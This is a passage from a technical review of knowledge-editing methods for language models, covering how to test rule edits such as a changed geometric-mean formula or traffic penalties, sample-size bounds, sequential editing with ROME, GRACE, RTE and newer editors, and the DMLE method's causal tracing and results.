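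sin θ₂ = n₁ sin θ₁ / n₂ = 1.5 × 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.625.

The formula without subscripts gives 0.5, so the question distinguishes all three. For positive indices, the edited law and Snell's law agree only when both materials have the same index, in which case the light doesn't bend under either. A question about light passing from water into water therefore couldn't distinguish them. The editor also has to choose values that give a sine between 0 and 1, or the question has no physical answer.

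A wrong number can come from bad arithmetic as well as from the wrong rule. Before the edit, GPT-J multiplied 12 by 13, got 156, and wrote that the result was greater than 12 and less than 13. That is true of √156, but the model never gave a value. A simple control is to ask for √(20 + 16) without mentioning the geometric mean. If the model can't do this, its failure on the real question isn't evidence about the edit. Choosing numbers whose sum is a perfect square makes the arithmetic easier, but a few questions should have answers that aren't whole numbers, in case the model has learned to handle only whole-number answers.

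The wording of a question can also give too much help. The prompt for 12 and 13 instructs the model to substitute the numbers into the geometric mean formula, which cues it to recall a formula. Other questions require the model to find the rule without that help.

| Question | New rule | Old rule |
|---|---|---|
| What is the geometric mean of 20 and 16? | 6 | 17.89 |
| The geometric mean of 16 and another number is 6. What is the other number? | 20 | 2.25 |
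| Is the geometric mean of 20 and 16 greater than 10? | No | Yes |
| What do you get if you add 4 to the geometric mean of 20 and 16? | 10 | 21.89 |

The backward question, which asks for the missing number, is worth including because ROME's fact edits work in only one direction. The yes-or-no question is the weakest of the four, since a model that guesses will be right half the time.

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues point out that benchmarks which include logical rules are laborious to formalise and hard to scale up. For a formula, though, a short program can generate thousands of test questions, calculate the answers under both the old and the new rule, and discard any question where the two answers are the same. This doesn't work for legal rules, because someone has to judge whether each invented case falls under the provision.

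### How many cases are enough

Testing a sample of a rule's cases can put an upper limit on how often the model is likely to misapply the rule, but it can't prove that the model always applies it correctly.

Suppose the model fails on a share p of all cases. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen case is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

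(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the upper 95% confidence bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Cases tested, all correct | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 cases, 3/n is a good approximation. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues has an average of ten instances per legal rule, and a model that got all ten right could still have a failure rate of up to 26%. Testing on one new pair of numbers, as in the published sample for the geometric mean, gives almost no information about that particular rule. A benchmark with one question for each of 200 rules can still be used to compare two editors, because the errors average out over many rules, but a developer who needs one rule to work has to test that rule much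 more thoroughly.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the population of interest. If a language model writes ten cases from the same legal rule, they may all describe a similar man destroying similar property. Answering those ten correctly is weaker evidence than answering ten varied cases correctly.

The editor also has to define the population precisely enough to sample from it, for example as "all ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 100" rather than "all pairs of numbers." The two numbers are equal in 1% of these pairs. An edited model might apply the new rule everywhere except to equal numbers, where it still gives the old answer. A random sample of 300 pairs has about a 5% chance of containing no equal numbers, in which case this model would get a perfect score. An editor who suspects this mistake can find it much faster by asking for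 the geometric mean of 8 and 8.

Combining random cases with deliberately chosen ones therefore makes sense. For a law that raises the drink-driving suspension from six months to twelve, the test could include three groups of cases.

- **Range:** random readings within the band from 0.20% to 0.80%, including some with three decimal places, such as 0.565%.
- **Boundaries:** 0.19%, 0.20%, 0.80% and 0.81%. The word "between" doesn't settle whether the end points belong to the band, so the editor has to decide this before writing the answers.
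- **Exceptions:** offences committed before the law changed, for which the suspension is still six months.

The matching groups for the geometric mean would start with random pairs of small numbers, large numbers and decimals. The second group would be boundary cases such as 0 and 9. The last would be the three numbers 3, 9 and 27, for which the earlier record of consequences still uses the old meaning.

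Sampling each range separately gives looser bounds on the error rate. Thirty correct answers in each of three ranges give an upper bound of 9.5% for each range, whereas 90 correct answers on cases drawn from the whole population give an overall bound of 3.3%. Without separate sampling, though, a range that makes up a small part of the population could go almost untested. The hand-picked boundary cases test where mistakes are most likely, but they don't count towards any bound because they weren't chosen at random.

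When a group is small, a program can test every case in it. The drink-driving band contains only 61 readings with two decimal places, so the program can count the model's errors instead of estimating how often they occur.

### Using a rule inside a longer argument

A model that passes these tests may still fail when the rule is only one step in a longer task. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure with edited facts, in which models correctly name the new prime minister after an edit but don't use that answer when asked which party the prime minister belongs to. The paper attributes this failure to pathways through the network that still lead to the old knowledge, even though the edit has changed the fact where it is stored.

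*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts* (February 2026) measured how large the gap can be. One of its experiments gave Qwen3-32B realistic new facts and tested the model on the facts themselves and on questions that required reasoning with them. The model answered either directly or after writing out its reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | New fact, direct answer | New fact, after reasoning | Reasoning question, direct answer | Reasoning question, after reasoning |
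|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| New facts in the prompt | 98.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 96.5 | 86.5 | 83.5 |

ROME's direct answers would have passed any reliability test. But the model could barely use the edited facts to answer other questions, and the edits mostly disappeared when it reasoned before replying. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* describes the same pattern in a different reasoning model.

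Fine-tuning did much better but scored only 37.5% after reasoning on questions that combined several new facts. The paper's own method scored 99.0% on these. It presents each new fact as part of a background story and generates questions that require combining the story with other knowledge. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees the story when it answers, and a second copy, the student, learns to give the same answers without the story.

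To test whether practice in reasoning was responsible, the researchers trained another student the same way, but on direct questions about the facts. On MQuAKE-CF, a benchmark of false facts, this student answered 36.0% of the reasoning questions correctly without writing out its reasoning, compared with 89.0% for the student trained on reasoning questions. This is good evidence that practice in using a fact matters, and not just the teacher-student procedure.

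The same student's score fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. In one example, it stated the false marriage that the edit had installed, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the pre-edit fact. Training the student on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. With the realistic facts, however, adding the reasoning made the results worse, apparently because the student copied steps irrelevant to the question.

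These experiments changed facts, so they don't show what would happen with a formula. But √(a + b) also conflicts with what the model learned in training, so a test of a rule edit should ask the model each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with reasoning.

If practice questions turn out to help with rules too, editors will want to include worked cases in the edit. They will then have to keep those cases, and close copies of them, out of the test. A model that has practised on 20 and 16 can answer 6 from memory, and the bound on its failure rate holds only if the test cases are drawn independently of the practice cases.

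## Making many rule edits in one model

A new traffic code can change hundreds of provisions on the same day. If a model is edited one provision at a time, the first edit should still hold after the last. Zhou and colleagues tested this kind of sequential editing on their benchmark of legal, medical and historical rules. They compared four existing editors with their own, Rule-Transfer Editing (RTE), which turns each rule into vectors and stores them outside the model's weights.

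### How Rule-Transfer Editing works

*Online Adaptation of Language Models with a Memory of Amortized Contexts* (Tack, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAC, a system that keeps a language model up to date as new documents arrive. RTE applies the same design to rules in four steps.

1. **Compress.** A modified T5, an older language model from Google, reads a rule's question and answer as one text and turns them into a set of vectors, φᵢ.
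2. **Store.** RTE adds φᵢ to a collection called the RuleBank. This takes one pass through T5 and no further training.
3. **Combine.** When a user asks a question x, a second T5 encodes it. A cross-attention network G then compares the encoded question with all n stored rules and blends them, giving most weight to the relevant ones: φ* = G(x, {φ₁, …, φₙ}).
4. **Insert.** The blend φ* contains a key and a value for each of 24 "virtual tokens" in every layer of the language model. RTE places them in front of the keys and values that come from the question itself.

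These keys and values belong to the attention blocks and have nothing to do with the MLP keys and values that ROME edits. In attention, each token has a query vector Q, which the block compares with all the keys. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value the token takes in. If K_r and V_r come from the rules and K_q and V_q from the question, the output is

softmax(Q[K_r; K_q]ᵀ)[V_r; V_q],

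where softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a virtual token gets a weight of 0.75 and a word in the question gets 0.25, three-quarters of the output comes from the rules.

The language model's weights stay frozen. Because the model processes the rule and the question together, RTE could in principle produce a different answer for each case, as the geometric mean formula requires. The benchmark doesn't test this, since each published instance has the same answer as its rule.

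### Training on derived cases

RTE's own networks need training before they can compress and combine rules. For this, Zhou and colleagues used 90% of the rules in each set and minimised the loss

L = L_r + 0.1 L_g + 0.1 L_p.

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a correct answer. L_r is for the rule as written, L_g for a reworded version, and L_p for an instance derived from the rule.

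The last term makes the comparison with other editors uneven. Before RTE receives a new rule about property damage, it has already been trained to apply thousands of other rules to people like Tom. ROME, GRACE and LoRA use only the text of the new rule. MEND also trains in advance, but Zhou and colleagues describe its objective as learning the new answer while keeping other outputs stable, with no term for derived cases.

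Practising on instances is a sensible way to build an editor, and RTE did have to apply rules that were absent from its training. But the experiment can't separate the benefit of this practice from the benefit of storing rules as vectors. Training RTE without L_p would help. For other loss weights, the paper reports only scores averaged over all three tests.

The test rules may also resemble the training rules, because the researchers generated several rules for each law and drug class. If they split the rules at random, RTE may often have trained on another rule about the same law or drug class.

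### Results after all the edits

The mixed set has 9,450 rules, so the 10% held back for testing is 945 rules. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for LLaMA-2-7B after all of these edits.

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE without the inserted vectors | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| LoRA | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 |
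| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| RTE | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

The top row serves as a baseline because RTE doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the inserted vectors should leave the unedited LLaMA-2-7B. ROME's scores are lower than this baseline, so its edits damaged the model. In the paper's case study, both ROME and LoRA produced repeated or meaningless words by this stage.

RTE was the only method that did much better than the baseline on all three tests, but its answers were often wrong or incomplete. Its exact-match scores were 17.25% for reliability (163 of 945 rules), 14.81% for generalisation and 25.46% for portability. Some of the reliability answers that didn't match word for word may still be correct, but their average F1 was only about 26%, assuming exact match and F1 were calculated on the same outputs.

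RTE matched more instances than rules, probably because historical items have short answers, such as "A.C. Milan", and more instances per rule than items in the other fields. Historical items make up a third of the mixed set's rules but probably nearly half of its instances. On the historical set alone, RTE matched 41.75% of instances exactly, compared with 15.20% on the legal set.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that RTE's average F1 over the three tests is 8.1 percentage points higher than GRACE's. By exact match, however, GRACE averages 28.79% and RTE 19.17%. GRACE's average comes almost entirely from reliability, as it matched 86.02% of the edited rules but only 0.03% of the instances. An editor who wants the model to apply a new penalty to drivers should therefore compare the portability scores rather than the averages.

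### Why GRACE repeats an edit but does not extend it

GRACE's high reliability and low portability follow from how it looks up an edit. Each entry in its codebook has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the chosen layer's input vector at the last token of the edited prompt. Hartvigsen and colleagues define the lookup as follows:

1. Take the vector that enters the layer at the last token of the new prompt.
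2. Find the nearest stored key.
3. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, replace the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise, let the layer work as usual.

If a user repeats the edited prompt exactly, the distance is zero and the model gives the stored answer. A question about Tom has different wording, so its vector may lie outside the radius.

GRACE shrinks its radii when edits with different answers lie close together, so a larger starting radius may not improve generalisation. If two such keys are 4 units apart, GRACE sets both radii to 2 so that they don't overlap. If a third edit with another answer then lands 1 unit from the first key, the first radius falls to 0.5. *WISE* (2024) traced this process over 15 edits in LLaMA-2-7B and found that the radii shrank exponentially. Starting radii from 1 to 500 all led to poor generalisation.

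Legal rules may make the problem worse. The published legal example ends with "what is the criminal prosecution?", and if many other rules end the same way, their last tokens may produce similar vectors even though the penalties differ. *WISE* argues that the last token's vector represents meaning poorly in models that generate text from left to right. This would help explain why GRACE did better in its original tests on T5, whose encoder reads the whole question at once. In those tests, GRACE stored 1,000 edits using only 137 keys, so one entry often served several prompts.

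Even a successful lookup would not be enough for a formula, because GRACE trains each value to produce one particular answer. If a request for the geometric mean of 20 and 16 triggered the entry for the new formula, that entry would push the model towards "√(a + b)" when the answer should be 6. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which they call "implication". In their example, an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but the model doesn't change its answer about the second-to-last pandemic to swine flu.

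GRACE generalises poorly from edits to ordinary facts as well as rules. In *WISE*, its reliability was 93% after 1,000 factual edits to LLaMA-2-7B, but it answered only 8% of rewordings correctly. The number of edits can't be the main cause, because its weakness on rules appeared after just three edits on the mixed set, when its F1 was 93.3% for reliability and 3.9% for both generalisation and portability.

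### Are the rules too hard, or are there too many edits?

ROME's results only partly support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that existing editors struggle with rules. After three edits on the mixed set, ROME had F1 scores of 85.9% for reliability, 93.3% for generalisation and 95.3% for portability, all higher than RTE's. It also did well on the historical set, with 93.3%, 100% and 72.6%, but scored only 12.9%, 15.2% and 5.9% on the legal set.

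The next table compares ROME's reliability on these rules with its reliability on facts in *WISE*, which used the same model and edited the same layer. All figures are percentages.

| Edits made | Facts | Mixed rules | Legal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | – | – |
| 3 | – | 85.9 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 64 | 37.7 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 23 | 6.1 | 18.5 |
| All (1,000 facts, 945 mixed rules, about 1,650 legal rules) | 1 | 0.5 | 10.7 |

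The scores for facts and rules use different measures, so small differences between the columns mean little. But ROME starts well on both facts and mixed rules, then collapses on both. Most of its failure on the mixed set therefore comes from making many edits in sequence, and would probably have happened with facts too.

The legal scores, by contrast, are already low after three edits and never fall much further, so accumulated damage doesn't explain them. One possible cause is that ROME writes its edit at the last token of a subject's name, and a provision that begins "If an individual intentionally destroys property" has no obvious subject like "Giorgio Morini" or "anticoagulant". Legal answers are also longer, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

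However, three edits are far too few to support a firm conclusion about either set. ROME matched the answers to all three reworded rules on the mixed set exactly, but by the earlier sample-size calculation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Such scores are also unstable: on the smaller GPT-2 XL, ROME's reliability on legal rules was 11.9% after three edits and 50.6% after ten. It reproduced three of those ten rules exactly, so it can edit some legal rules successfully.

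A better experiment would make each rule edit in a fresh copy of the model, test that copy, and discard it. Failures would show how hard the rules are for the editor. Repeating the test with all the edits in one model would show how much damage the sequence adds. Zhou and colleagues report no scores for fewer than three edits, and their scores at three, ten and a hundred edits may differ because the rules differ.

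The damage also depends on the type of model and on whether the editor makes the changes one at a time or all at once. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), ROME still had a reliability of about 99% after 100 successive factual edits to diffusion language models, which fill in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *WISE*, MEMIT had a reliability of 4% after 1,000 edits made one at a time, but 69% when it made all 1,000 at once. An editor who knows every change in a new traffic code in advance could therefore make them together, though nobody in these studies has tried this with rules. Making edits together would be less suitable for corrections that arrive week by week.

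### The costs of keeping rules in a store

RTE avoids most of the damage that sequential editing does to ROME. Its reliability on the mixed set fell from 44.7% after 100 edits to 38.8% after all 945. This slow decline fits earlier results for MAC. When Tack and colleagues added 1,400 documents to a store in GPT-2 XL, the model kept 96.2% of its original score on questions about the first 200.

The disadvantage is that the store grows with every rule. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, a set of 24 virtual tokens contains 24 × 32 × 2 = 1,536 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. If the RuleBank keeps every rule at this size, as the paper's description suggests, each rule takes up about 12.6 megabytes at two bytes per number, compared with a few hundred bytes for its text. The 945 test rules would then need about 12 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model itself.

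Zhou and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring rules to save space. Tack and colleagues did this with documents by averaging the most similar entries, and performance held up quite well. Rules are riskier to merge. For example, the drink-driving penalty for readings between 0.20% and 0.80% is probably a close neighbour of the penalty for higher readings, and averaging the two could blur the boundary that determines a driver's sentence.

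Another drawback is that RTE has no gate, so it adds a blend of stored rules even to unrelated questions. Its networks could in principle learn to make that blend harmless, but the training loss covers only questions that some stored rule answers and has no term for leaving other answers unchanged.

A store does make edits easier to undo. If a court strikes down a provision, an operator could delete its entry, whereas an edit to the weights is hard to isolate after hundreds of others. If a provision changes twice, though, someone has to remove the older version, or RTE may blend the two. The experiments don't test this case.

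The most important missing comparison is with a search program that puts the right provision in the prompt. Tack and colleagues made this comparison for documents, using LLaMA-2-7B and BM25, a standard keyword search method. The scores are F1, in percent.

| What the model receives | F1 |
|---|---|
| MAC's vectors | 23.90 |
| One document found by BM25 | 54.17 |
| One document found by BM25, plus MAC's vectors | 56.55 |
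| Five documents found by BM25 | 71.83 |
| Five documents found by BM25, plus MAC's vectors | 74.89 |

The models that used BM25 had also trained with retrieved documents, so the search program alone doesn't explain their results. Even so, the vectors alone did much worse than the text, and adding them to the text helped only a little. Rules are shorter than documents and may lose less information when compressed. DynaRule, which also inserts rule vectors into a frozen model, did better than search on invented rules. RTE might therefore do better than search too, but the published results don't show whether it does.

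Both models in these experiments, LLaMA-2-7B (2023) and GPT-2 XL (2019), are old and small by current standards. RTE scored nearly the same on both, with F1 scores of 43.4%, 39.9% and 34.9% on GPT-2 XL. This may mean that its results depend largely on the T5 networks and little on the language model. A stronger model would be better at using a provision in its prompt, which would make search harder to beat.

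### Newer editors and long sequences of facts

Several editing methods from 2025 and 2026 change the model's weights and keep working through far longer sequences of edits than ROME does. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) introduced one called GLIME, which fine-tunes selected MLP layers on each new fact and adds three safeguards.

- **Preference optimisation.** GLIME also trains the model on unrelated prompts, each with a better reply y⁺ and a worse reply y⁻. The loss is −log σ(log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss falls as the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one, which helps to preserve the model's general behaviour.
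- **Replay.** Each edit includes a few earlier edits, so that the model practises them again.
- **Projection.** GLIME removes the part of each weight change that lies along directions important to earlier edits. For example, if earlier edits used the direction (1, 0) and the new change is (3, 4), GLIME applies only (0, 4).

The table shows results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after about 1,000 successive factual edits. The model generated its answers freely. AlphaEdit, the strongest competitor, restricts weight changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use.

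| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Multiple-choice questions | Questions needing several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GRACE | 3.5 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.4 | 51.4 | 43.4 | 7.9 |
| GLIME | 83.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 18.4 |

In a longer test of 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000, while GLIME's remained much more stable.

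Removing the preference training barely changed GLIME's reliability (83.0% to 82.6%) but cut its multiple-choice score from 63.3% to 1.4%, a drop that testing reliability alone would not have revealed. The model may have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, or it may have memorised the facts in a form it couldn't use.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied even longer sequences of edits in *More Edits, More Stable*. They noticed that the editing methods that still work after so many edits share a step called lifelong normalisation. For each edit, these methods calculate how a layer's output should change, then subtract the running average of all such changes so far and divide by their running standard deviation. The average is the part of the change that many edits share, which would otherwise add up from one edit to the next. After this step, the weight changes for different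 edits are nearly perpendicular and interfere little with one another.

The researchers also built an editor, StableEdit, on this principle. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the ZsRE questions, its reliability was 90.61%, compared with 0.14% for MEMIT. On another dataset, reliability was 72.44% after 500,000 edits, up from 24.92% before editing. Hundreds of weight edits therefore don't have to ruin a model, although the results for ROME might suggest they do.

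None of these long sequences contains general rules. The GLIME paper names this as a limitation, since its edits are unrelated facts. Its closest equivalent to applying a rule is answering questions that need several facts, and GLIME answered fewer than one in five correctly.

The explanation for StableEdit's success also depends on the edits being unrelated. Ma and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that interference between two edits fades if the specific changes they require have little in common. But the provisions of a traffic code are closely related. For example, the penalties for neighbouring alcohol readings may differ only in a few numbers, so their edits could push the weights in similar directions and interfere with each other, even in an editor that can hold half a million separate facts.

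## Changing the weights where each form of a rule is held

The three forms of a single rule may interfere with each other when an editor writes them into the same weights, just as two neighbouring provisions may. For example, the formula, the description and the worked instance of the geometric mean share a subject but need different answers. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE). They first look for the layers where a model holds each form, then edit formulas and descriptions in one group of layers and instances in another.

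### Causal tracing

To find the layers, Wang and colleagues use causal tracing, which runs the model three times on each prompt.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt x as usual. The researcher saves its internal states and notes the probability of the right answer, y.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which turns x into x̃. The model can no longer tell what the question is about, so the probability of y usually drops.
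3. **Restored run.** The model reads x̃ again, but the researcher replaces its state at layer l with the state saved from the clean run.

The effect of layer l is the amount of probability that the restoration brings back:

r(l) = p(y | x̃, with layer l restored) − p(y | x̃).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model names Seattle as the Space Needle's city with a probability of 0.923, which falls to 0.001 after noise is added. If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.4, that layer's effect would be 0.399. Averaging this effect over many prompts shows which layers matter most.

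Wang and colleagues traced the three forms separately, using the original rules. Their prompts for the geometric mean were as follows.

| Form | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The formula for the geometric mean of a and b is | √(ab) |
| Description | The geometric mean can be described as | taking the nth root of the product |
| Instance | The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is | 9 |

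In all four models tested, the strongest effects were at the last token of the subject ("mean" in this example). The layers with the largest effects differed between instances and the other two forms.

| Model | Number of layers | Peak for formula and description | Peak for instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 28 | 2–4 | 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3–5 | 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 32 | 7–9 | 15–16 |

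### What the peaks mean

The tracing set has 1,000 prompts for each form, made by copying 200 prompts five times. Repeating a prompt with fresh noise gives a steadier average for that rule but adds no new rules, so an error margin that treated the 1,000 prompts as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

The set also includes every rule, whether or not the model knew it. Hase and colleagues traced only facts that their model completed correctly, because a model may hold no knowledge of a fact it gets wrong. The same concern applies to rules. When asked for the formula for the geometric mean, GPT-J left out the square root.

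The wording of a prompt can also move a peak. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three sentences and got peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20 of 48, a spread of about 17% of the model's depth. By comparison, the gap between formulas and instances is about 39% of the depth in GPT-J and about 23% in LLaMA-3. Averaging over 200 rules removes some of the variation from wording, but it can't remove the effect of a template that all the prompts for one form share.

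Wang and colleagues connect their result with earlier findings that early layers deal more with concepts and symbols and middle layers more with calculation. The geometric mean prompts don't fit this explanation well. These models process text from left to right, so the state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the instance prompt, "mean" comes before 3, 9 and 27, so the model can't be calculating with those numbers at that point.

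The description prompt also begins with "The geometric mean", so in the clean run both prompts produce the same states at "mean" in every layer. Their peaks can differ only because the rest of each prompt uses those states differently. For example, the words after "mean" in a numerical question may draw on a deeper layer than those in a request for a description. An editor could still use this difference, but it wouldn't show that the model stores the instance in a separate place.

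### MEMIT's update

DMLE changes weights in the same way as MEMIT, which looks for a matrix W' that keeps two sums of squared errors small:

Σ‖W'k − v‖² over the old pairs + Σ‖W'k − v‖² over the new pairs.

Let K and V hold the old keys and values, K₁ and V₁ the new ones, and let C = KKᵀ as before. The original matrix W was the best fit to the old pairs, so WC = VKᵀ. The best fit to all the pairs satisfies

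W'(C + K₁K₁ᵀ) = VKᵀ + V₁K₁ᵀ.

Writing W' = W + Δ and subtracting the first equation from the second gives

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V₁ − WK₁.

R is the gap between the new values and what W returns for the new keys.

The earlier two-dimensional example for ROME shows how the two methods differ. In it, W returned every key unchanged, C had rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the edit was supposed to make the key (1, 1) return (1, 6).

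- The gap R is (0, 5).
- C + K₁K₁ᵀ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2/9, −1/9) and (−1/9, 5/9).
- Δ has rows (0, 0) and (5/9, 20/9), so the key now returns (1, 3.78).

ROME closes the whole gap but produces a total squared error of 20 on the old keys, while MEMIT closes only five-ninths of the gap and keeps that error to about 6.2. In practice, Meng and colleagues multiply their estimate of C by a setting, typically 15,000, that controls how strongly MEMIT protects old knowledge.

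MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first finds the change to the vector after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of this change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT edits the layers in order and recalculates each time, because changing one layer alters the input to later ones.

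The instance peak in GPT-J, at layers 13 to 15, is well outside this range. Meng and colleagues also state that the kind of knowledge they studied doesn't include mathematics.

### Two updates for one rule

DMLE replaces MEMIT's single range of layers with two groups, each with its own objective. The subscripts f, d and i stand for formula, description and instance.

- **Early layers:** minimise Σ‖Wk_f − v_f‖² + Σ‖Wk_d − v_d‖².
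- **Middle layers:** minimise Σ‖Wk_i − v_i‖².

As printed, both objectives lack MEMIT's sum over the old pairs, so they don't penalize damage to other knowledge. A key in GPT-J has 16,384 numbers, so infinitely many matrices would fit a handful of new pairs perfectly, and most of them would ruin the model. Wang and colleagues say their implementation follows MEMIT's procedure, so their code probably includes the missing sum.

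The first objective has another difficulty. MEMIT computes a key from random text followed by the subject's name. If DMLE does the same, the formula, description and instance of the geometric mean share a key at any one layer because they share a subject. But a matrix can't map one key to two different values. If the formula needed the value (4, 0) and the description needed (0, 4), the least-squares solution would be their average, (2, 2). The edit would work only if this average led the model to give both answers. An editing method can avoid this problem by searching from the start for one value that suits both prompts.

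The compromise would be harder if the same layers also had to hold a third value for the instance, so storing that value in other layers would help. DMLE's design could therefore work better simply because it writes to two places, even if tracing revealed nothing about where a model holds its rules.

However, the two updates can't be confined to their own kinds of question. When a prompt begins with "The geometric mean", the model processes "mean" through both groups of layers before it processes the rest. Both updates therefore affect the answer, whether it is a formula or a number.

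### How DMLE scored

Wang and colleagues tested DMLE on RuleEdit-200. The table compares it with prompting and with MEMIT. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Prompting | 67.00 | 51.16 | – | 30.92 | 18.88 |
| | MEMIT | 88.88 | 41.83 | 44.75 | 23.08 | 11.25 |
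| | DMLE | 95.00 | 58.17 | 46.79 | 59.19 | 84.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompting | 92.59 | 66.67 | – | 52.78 | 27.16 |
| | MEMIT | 97.16 | 51.67 | 48.25 | 36.50 | 20.25 |
| | DMLE | 96.50 | 58.17 | 51.00 | 63.51 | 85.50 |
| Qwen2-7B | Prompting | 93.17 | 63.17 | – | 50.58 | 29.13 |
| | MEMIT | 97.83 | 51.67 | 46.25 | 39.92 | 19.63 |
| | DMLE | 98.17 | 63.33 | 52.08 | 64.58 | 87.63 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Prompting | 95.17 | 65.17 | – | 38.58 | 28.00 |
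| | MEMIT | 53.50 | 37.83 | 23.00 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| | DMLE | 54.16 | 40.67 | 34.38 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

The paper's main claim is that DMLE beats the strongest other method by an average of 13.91 points on instance portability and 50.19 points on rule understanding. Prompting was the strongest other method on both measures for every model. DMLE's lead varied widely between models. On instance portability, it was 28.3 points on GPT-J but only 2.6 on LLaMA-3.

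DMLE did much worse on LLaMA-3 than on the other models. After a DMLE edit, LLaMA-3 gave the new answer to 54% of the prompts used for the edit, compared with 95% for prompting. Prompting also handled rewordings better than DMLE on LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5-7B.

DMLE's locality was between 34% and 52%, slightly better than MEMIT's on three models and 11 points better on LLaMA-3. But about half or more of the answers that should have stayed the same failed the test. It's hard to tell how many of these failures the edits caused without the unedited models' scores on the same questions.

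### Most of the gain comes from supplying all three forms

The comparison on rule understanding is uneven because DMLE edits the formula, the description and the instance together, while the other methods edit one form at a time and their scores are averaged over the three kinds of edit. A model edited with only the new formula, for example, has to infer the description and the instance, both of which are included in the DMLE edit.

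Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation, which changes or removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. Two of the tested versions edit all three forms of the rule, but only in the layers usually edited to change facts. The table gives instance portability (IP) and rule understanding (RU) in percent, with MEMIT's scores from the main experiment for comparison.

| Forms edited | Layers | Updates | Qwen2-7B IP | Qwen2-7B RU | LLaMA-3-8B IP | LLaMA-3-8B RU |
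|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (MEMIT) | Usual | One | 39.92 | 19.63 | 26.58 | 12.38 |
| All three | Usual | Three separate | 50.58 | 82.50 | 35.50 | 42.25 |
| All three | Usual | One joint | 51.42 | 84.25 | 37.25 | 43.00 |
| All three | Traced | Three separate | 63.92 | 84.88 | 40.42 | 44.25 |
| All three (DMLE) | Traced | Formula and description joint, instance separate | 64.58 | 87.63 | 41.21 | 45.88 |

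On Qwen2-7B, DMLE scores 68 points higher than MEMIT on rule understanding. Editing all three forms of the rule in the usual layers accounts for 62.9 of those points (92%), and for 89% of the gain on LLaMA-3. The traced layers and the joint update together add only 5.1 points on Qwen2-7B and 3.6 on LLaMA-3.

The same objection applies to the 50.19-point lead over prompting if each prompt also contained only one form, as the paper's description implies. A prompt containing the new formula, description and worked instance together would be a fairer comparison and easy to test.

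The choice of layers matters more for instance portability. On Qwen2-7B, MEMIT scores 39.92%. Editing all three forms in the usual layers raises the score to 50.58%, the same as prompting, and DMLE raises it to 64.58%. The step to DMLE accounts for more than half of the total gain.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If each of 200 independent rules counts as a pass or a failure, a score of 60% has a standard error of

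√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 points.

The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.9 points if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Both methods were tested on the same rules, so the actual standard error may be smaller, but calculating it would require the results for each rule.

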